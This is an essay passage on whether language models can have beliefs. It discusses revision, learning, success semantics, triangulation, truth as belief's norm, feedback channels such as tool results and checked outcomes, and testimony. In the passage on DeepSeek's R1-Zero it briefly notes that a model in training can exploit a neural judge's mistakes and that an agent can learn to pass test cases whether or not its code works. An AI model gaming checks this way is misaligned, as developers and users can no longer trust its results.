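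To illustrate the word's ordinary use, Shanahan describes someone asking whether a pot is full of water. Another person walks over, looks into the pot and reports back. A simple chatbot can't do this, but an agent that runs a command to see whether a file exists does something fairly similar, as does an assistant that examines a picture from a user's phone. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain such abilities, so his verdict on the simple chatbots of 2022 doesn't settle what to say about these systems.

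### Four ways to depend on the world

The person who looks into the pot can change her mind about the water. She has learned what full pots look like, she can act successfully on what she finds out, and she shares the pot with the person who asked. Philosophers have based four requirements for belief on these facts about her, and a system can meet some of them without meeting the others.

Grace Helton holds that believers must be able to revise their beliefs. As Goldstein and Levinstein present her argument, someone who believes a claim ought to give it up when she gets strong evidence against it. But nobody is obliged to do something she can't do, so a believer must be able to give up her beliefs. If a model can't learn anything after training, then by this argument it has no beliefs.

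Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn after training, through *in-context learning*, in which a model's outputs adapt to information in its context while its weights stay the same. For example, GPT-3 might be better at giving Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They also cite a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues, which compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that infers the hidden concept behind a series of examples. Like the ideal reasoner, GPT-2 learned quickly and improved as it got more examples.

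The example of Marie Curie shows only that a model can pick up what kind of answer the user wants. Cappelen and Dever have a better example of a model giving up a claim. They told ChatGPT that a bag contained 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT said it was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered its confidence to 0%.

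But this kind of revision leaves the weights unchanged. Goldstein and Levinstein say that Helton's argument might therefore allow models to have occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. On this view, the weights contain representations that guide what the model does but aren't beliefs, because no evidence can change them.

A defender of standing beliefs could argue that the geography teacher can't revise her belief about Burundi while asleep either. She still has the belief because she could revise it when awake, and a model could revise its answer once someone gave it a context. But the comparison fails because the model loses its revision when the session ends. If the teacher returned to her old opinion every morning, whatever she had learned the day before, we would doubt that she was able to give it up.

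Cappelen and Dever also argue that updating can't be necessary for belief, because many dogmatic people ignore the evidence and still have beliefs. This is a good objection to the view that believers always update well, but it is weaker against Helton and Shanahan, who require only the ability to update. A stubborn man who refuses to read the evidence could still change his mind if he read it. People with delusions that no evidence can shift are a harder case. Anyone who accepts Helton's argument has to say either that these people retain the ability in some sense or that their delusions aren't beliefs.

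Fred Dretske required a particular kind of learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a young bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Seeing a monarch already put the bird into a certain visual state, but after this meal that state makes it turn away. Learning has given the state control over the bird's behaviour because of what the state indicates, so its function is now to indicate monarchs. If it makes the bird turn away from a harmless butterfly that looks similar, it has misrepresented that butterfly. Dretske thought the individual had to do the learning. An inherited reflex wouldn't count, because the experience of the animal's ancestors explains it.

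Frank Ramsey proposed a different connection between belief and the world in "Facts and Propositions" (1927). He imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that their being poisonous would make the chicken's belief true. In 1990, Jamie Whyte developed the idea into *success semantics*, the theory that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it leads to will satisfy the believer's desires.

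A single action isn't enough to identify this condition. The teacher's drive south will get her to Burundi only if Burundi lies south of Rwanda and there is petrol in the tank. To separate her belief about where Burundi is from her belief about the petrol, we have to consider other actions she could take. She could bet on where Burundi is, or point to it on a map, and either would succeed with an empty tank as long as Burundi is south of Rwanda. Success semantics requires only that what she does would succeed if her belief were true, not that the world has ever corrected her.

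Donald Davidson thought that belief also required another person. When a child says "cow", the cause could be the cow, the light reaching her eyes or the activity in her retinas, and her response alone doesn't settle which of these it is about. If an adult also responds to the cow, and the two of them respond to each other, then the cow is where the two chains of causes meet. Davidson called this *triangulation*, after the way a surveyor finds the distance to an object by taking its direction from two places. He also held that a believer must understand that she could be wrong, and that people come to understand this by communicating with one another.

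Davidson's requirement is the most demanding of the four, and he accepted that it excludes animals without language. A castaway who had grown up alone could learn which berries were poisonous and stay healthy by changing her mind about one of them. Davidson would still deny that she had beliefs, which many people will find harder to accept than the claim that a chatbot has none. Shanahan also writes that people "triangulate" on objective reality, but he distinguishes his argument from Davidson's. He is asking what must be in place for a sentence to reflect a belief, not whether there can be belief without language.

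### Truth as the standard of correctness

A model could respond to evidence in all these ways and still have no states that ought to be true. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate how belief differs from imagination with someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. If she isn't the head chef, there is nothing wrong with imagining that she is, but believing it would be defective, even if the belief gave her confidence in the kitchen. Philosophers often express this by saying that truth is the norm of belief.

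Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model's states don't have this standard. Training adjusts those states to help predict text, so a state is defective if it makes the predictions worse, whether or not it represents the world correctly. They think this holds even if the network contains an accurate model of the world. If a simpler but false model predicted the training text better, it would not be defective.

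The two standards can diverge when most documents repeat a misconception. Suppose that 80% of the training texts that open in a certain way continue with the myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and the other 20% contradict it. A network that can't distinguish the two groups gets the lowest average loss, 0.500 nats, by giving the myth a probability of 0.8. If it gave the truth a probability of 0.9, its average loss would be 1.863 nats.

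The context may help the network distinguish the texts. Suppose one text in five is a reference work, and 90% of reference works state the truth, compared with 2.5% of other texts. The truth still appears in 20% of texts overall. A network that recognises reference works can give the truth a probability of 0.9 in those and 0.025 elsewhere, which lowers its average loss from 0.500 to 0.159 nats. It now separates a mostly reliable source from a mostly unreliable one, which is useful if developers later train it to answer as a reference work would. However, the loss does not depend on which source is reliable. If the reference works had repeated the myth and the other texts had contradicted it, the network would have learned to separate them just as well.

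Facts about lightning can still affect the network through other texts. Lightning strikes the Empire State Building about twenty times a year, and a network that represents this will better predict news reports about the building. The network might therefore represent the truth about lightning and still give the myth a probability of 0.8 after the original opening. Hofweber and colleagues would call the representation accurate but deny that it is a belief.

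Hofweber and colleagues' argument may prove too much, like the claim that a state selected for predicting text can only be about text. True beliefs were useful to our ancestors only as a means to surviving and having children, yet people's false beliefs are still defective as beliefs. So either the standard of truth doesn't come from what selection rewarded, or a state can have that standard even though truth was only a means to something else. Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why the same couldn't be true of a base model.

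They identify three ways in which a model's states could acquire truth as their standard:

- **Further training** can reward truthful answers, for example through people's ratings.
- **Perception**, such as input from a camera, can make a model's states responsive to how things are.
- **Selected texts** can make truth part of what the training is for, if developers choose them because they are true.

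The last of these has a strange consequence. Two companies might train models on the same texts, one because the texts were true and the other because they were cheap. The models could have identical weights, but only the first company's model would have beliefs. Anyone who thinks Swampman has beliefs will object for the same reason.

Hofweber and colleagues also use the standard of truth to explain when a model ought to be consistent. Texts on the internet contradict each other, so a base model that predicts them well will produce contradictions too, and this is not a failure. The world contains no contradictions, so a model that is supposed to produce true answers ought to avoid them. On their view, a base model that contradicts itself is *arational*, like a toaster, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. They consider an assistant trained to be truthful *irrational* when it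 contradicts itself, as a person would be, because it violates norms that do apply to it.

The philosopher Hernandez Flowerman draws a broader conclusion from the norms of belief. She argues that if belief has any norm, whether only in a trivial or conceptual sense or in a stronger one, language models can't have beliefs because of how they are built. Hofweber and colleagues also accept a norm of truth, so accepting one doesn't settle whether models can have beliefs. The dispute is about what makes a norm apply to a system. If the system must be able to recognise the norm and feel bound by it, today's models may well fail, but babies and dogs probably fail too. If a state only needs to have the function of being true, training could supply that function.

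### What each channel can correct

Developers and users can give a system feedback through several channels. The table shows how far each one meets the four requirements and whether it can make truth the standard for a model's states.

| Channel | Revision | Learning | Success depends on | Triangulation | Truth as the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Yes, to fit the text | Yes, for predicting text | The text | No | Only if developers chose the texts for truth |
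| Context | Until the session ends | Not in the weights | The world, if someone acts on the answer | Partly | Depends on earlier training |
| Tool results | Until the session ends | Not in the weights | The world | Possible, if a user examines the same thing | Arguably, as with a camera |
| Ratings | During training | Yes | What raters accept | No | If raters reward truth |
| Checked outcomes | During training | Yes | What the check measures | No | If passing the check requires truth |
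| Lasting memory | Across sessions | In the notes | The world, if the agent acts on its notes | Possible, if users correct the notes | Depends on earlier training |

Pretraining comes closest to meeting Dretske's requirement. Gradient descent strengthens a state's influence on the outputs because of what that state indicates, much as the bird's bad meal did. But it's unclear whether pretraining is more like one bird's learning or the evolution of a species. A new copy of the model has the results of the training without having gone through it. If training is more like evolution, Dretske would still require the copy to learn something for itself.

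Pretraining provides much less support for applying success semantics. A prediction succeeds if it matches the next token, and no prediction changes which token comes next. If a document repeats the myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice, predicting the myth succeeds even though lightning can strike the same building many times.

A chatbot's *context* can contain new evidence, as the marbles example shows. But ChatGPT would have changed its answer in the same way if the marbles had been part of a story. To find out whether a system distinguishes evidence from fiction, a tester could, for example, tell it that Burundi's government has moved to a new city, once as news and once as the plot of a novel. If the system later addresses a real letter to the new city only in the first case, it distinguished the news from the fiction.

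*Tools* let a system get evidence that no user has chosen for it. Suppose a coding agent has a credence of 0.9 that a file called "settings" exists. It tries to open the file and gets an error message saying that there is no such file. If the file exists, the probability of this message is 0.01, perhaps because the disk has a fault. If the file doesn't exist, the probability is 0.95. The agent's credence should fall to

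(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.009/0.104 ≈ 0.087.

To check whether it does, we need a way to measure credence. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking a model whether a claim is true and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it could assent ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and all the ways it could dissent. If these totals are *as* and *ds*, its credence is

cr = *as* / (*as* + *ds*).

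This leaves out replies that do neither, such as a refusal to answer. Before the agent tries to open the file, assenting replies might have a probability of 0.63 and dissenting ones 0.07, which gives a credence of 0.9. After the error message, they might have 0.06 and 0.63, which gives 0.087. The agent would then have updated just as it should. (Hofweber and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't work for a model that can lie about what it believes.)

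A good reasoner would also consider where the message came from. If the agent might be looking in the wrong folder, the message is quite likely even if the file exists. If that likelihood is 0.4 instead of 0.01, the agent's credence that the file exists should fall only to 0.36/0.455, or about 0.79, and it would make sense to check the folder before creating a new file. We can distinguish an agent that uses the message as evidence about the file from one that has learned a habit about the phrase "no such file" by whether it reacts differently when it has reason to doubt the folder.

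The agent's next action also depends on the file rather than on what people usually write. If it tries to use a file that doesn't exist, its program will fail, however plausible the code looks. Ramsey and Whyte had this kind of success in mind. Something like triangulation is also possible. Suppose the agent reports that line 12 of a file contains a mistake, the user opens the file and disagrees, and the agent reads the line again and finds that the user has an older version. They have compared responses to the same object and used the difference to find the error. Davidson would also want the agent to understand that the user has her own view of the file, and one corrected mistake is weak evidence that it does.

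Developers can make such lessons last by rewarding outcomes. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it had trained from a base model without first training it on examples of good answers. A program checked R1-Zero's final answers to mathematics problems against the correct ones and ran its code for programming problems on test cases. R1-Zero produced a group of answers to each question, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

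DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the answers, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes. A program that runs the code avoids part of the problem with human ratings, which reward whatever the raters think is true. But it measures only what its test cases cover, and an agent can learn to pass the tests whether or not the program works. Training on checked outcomes also rewards only the result, so it doesn't give feedback on each claim in a model's reasoning. If R1-Zero made two mistakes that cancelled out, it would get the full reward, and training would make both mistakes more likely.

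*Lasting memory* can keep a correction after the session ends, so that the agent doesn't return to its old view the way the forgetful teacher would. But it can also keep a mistake. If the coding agent has noted that the test server is down, it will keep avoiding the server after someone repairs it, and so never see the evidence that would correct the note. People do this too when they avoid a restaurant for years after one bad meal. To check whether an agent with memory is open to correction, a tester can repair the server and see whether the agent ever tries it again, or at least gives an old note less weight than a new one.

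### Beliefs that rest on testimony

Most people who believe that Julius Caesar was murdered in 44 BC know about it only from books and teachers. If historians had the year wrong, these people would probably never find out, and nothing they did would fail because of it. Requiring that the world be able to correct each belief would rule out most of their beliefs about ancient history. Applying this requirement only to language models would be unfair.

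Cappelen and Dever go further and argue, against Shanahan, that being told something is itself a way of encountering facts. When they told ChatGPT about the marbles, they connected it to facts about them. On their view, ChatGPT is not cut off from the world because its contact passes through what people write, any more than a person is cut off because hers passes through her eyes and ears.

Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that people can check one source of evidence against another, for example by touching something when they doubt what they see, whereas a text-only chatbot can only check testimony against more testimony. They reply that more testimony can settle doubts about earlier testimony. A sceptic could distrust all testimony at once, but she could equally distrust all the senses at once. If she wants the chatbot to compare its evidence with the world itself, without using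 further evidence, people can't do that either.

This is a good reply to a general sceptic, but it understates the value of a second kind of evidence when testimony comes from a common source. Suppose each report of an event is three times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't, and a reader starts with a credence of 0.5. Five independent reports should raise her credence to about 0.996. If four of the writers copied the fifth, it should rise only to 0.75. The texts that repeat the myth about lightning may nearly all be copies, in which case reading more of them won't help. A person can look up the records of a lightning detector, and so can an agent with web access. A chatbot limited to its training and its user's messages can use those records only if they are mentioned there.

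Cappelen and Dever themselves doubt that training data counts as testimony. A network doesn't understand English at the start of training, so it can't learn from the texts by being told things. Models also reject some of what is in their training data and know some things that aren't there. Cappelen and Dever suggest that when a model says Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia and nobody has mentioned this in the conversation, its evidence might instead be its own tendency to continue a text in a certain way. Long exposure to a language similarly trains us to recognise an ungrammatical sentence without knowing which rule it breaks.

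The comparison with grammar is imperfect because facts such as the capital of Mongolia don't depend on what people write about them. Grammar does depend on how people speak, so exposure to their speech is an excellent guide to it. A tendency learned from text is a good guide to facts only where the writers were right, and text that repeats the myth about lightning produces the same kind of tendency.

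Shanahan says that his condition concerns what a system needs in order to have any beliefs at all, not any specific belief, so he can accept that people have beliefs about Caesar. The world corrects the geography teacher about buses, recipes and the names of her pupils, so she meets the condition and can have beliefs about ancient Rome that nothing will ever correct.

Getting feedback about files is not enough to show that an agent can have beliefs about Rome. If someone taped a thermostat to an encyclopedia, the combined object would respond to the temperature of the room and contain a great deal about Rome, but the feedback about temperature would do nothing for the pages about Rome. Feedback on one subject helps the teacher with another because she uses the same abilities for both. She has learned from experience that people misremember dates and repeat rumours, and she can apply this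 when two books disagree about a battle.

We can test whether an agent is more like the teacher or the thermostat with the encyclopedia. Suppose it is using an archive that contains a list of the files on a server and an account of a Roman siege. It looks for ten of the listed files and finds that four don't exist. We then ask how confident it is in the archive's account of the siege, and compare its answer with one from a session in which all ten files existed. If it is less confident after the errors, but no less confident in an unrelated history of the same siege, then being wrong about the files has affected how it judges a claim about Rome. If its confidence in the archive's account is the same in both sessions, the feedback about files gives us little reason to attribute beliefs about Rome to it.
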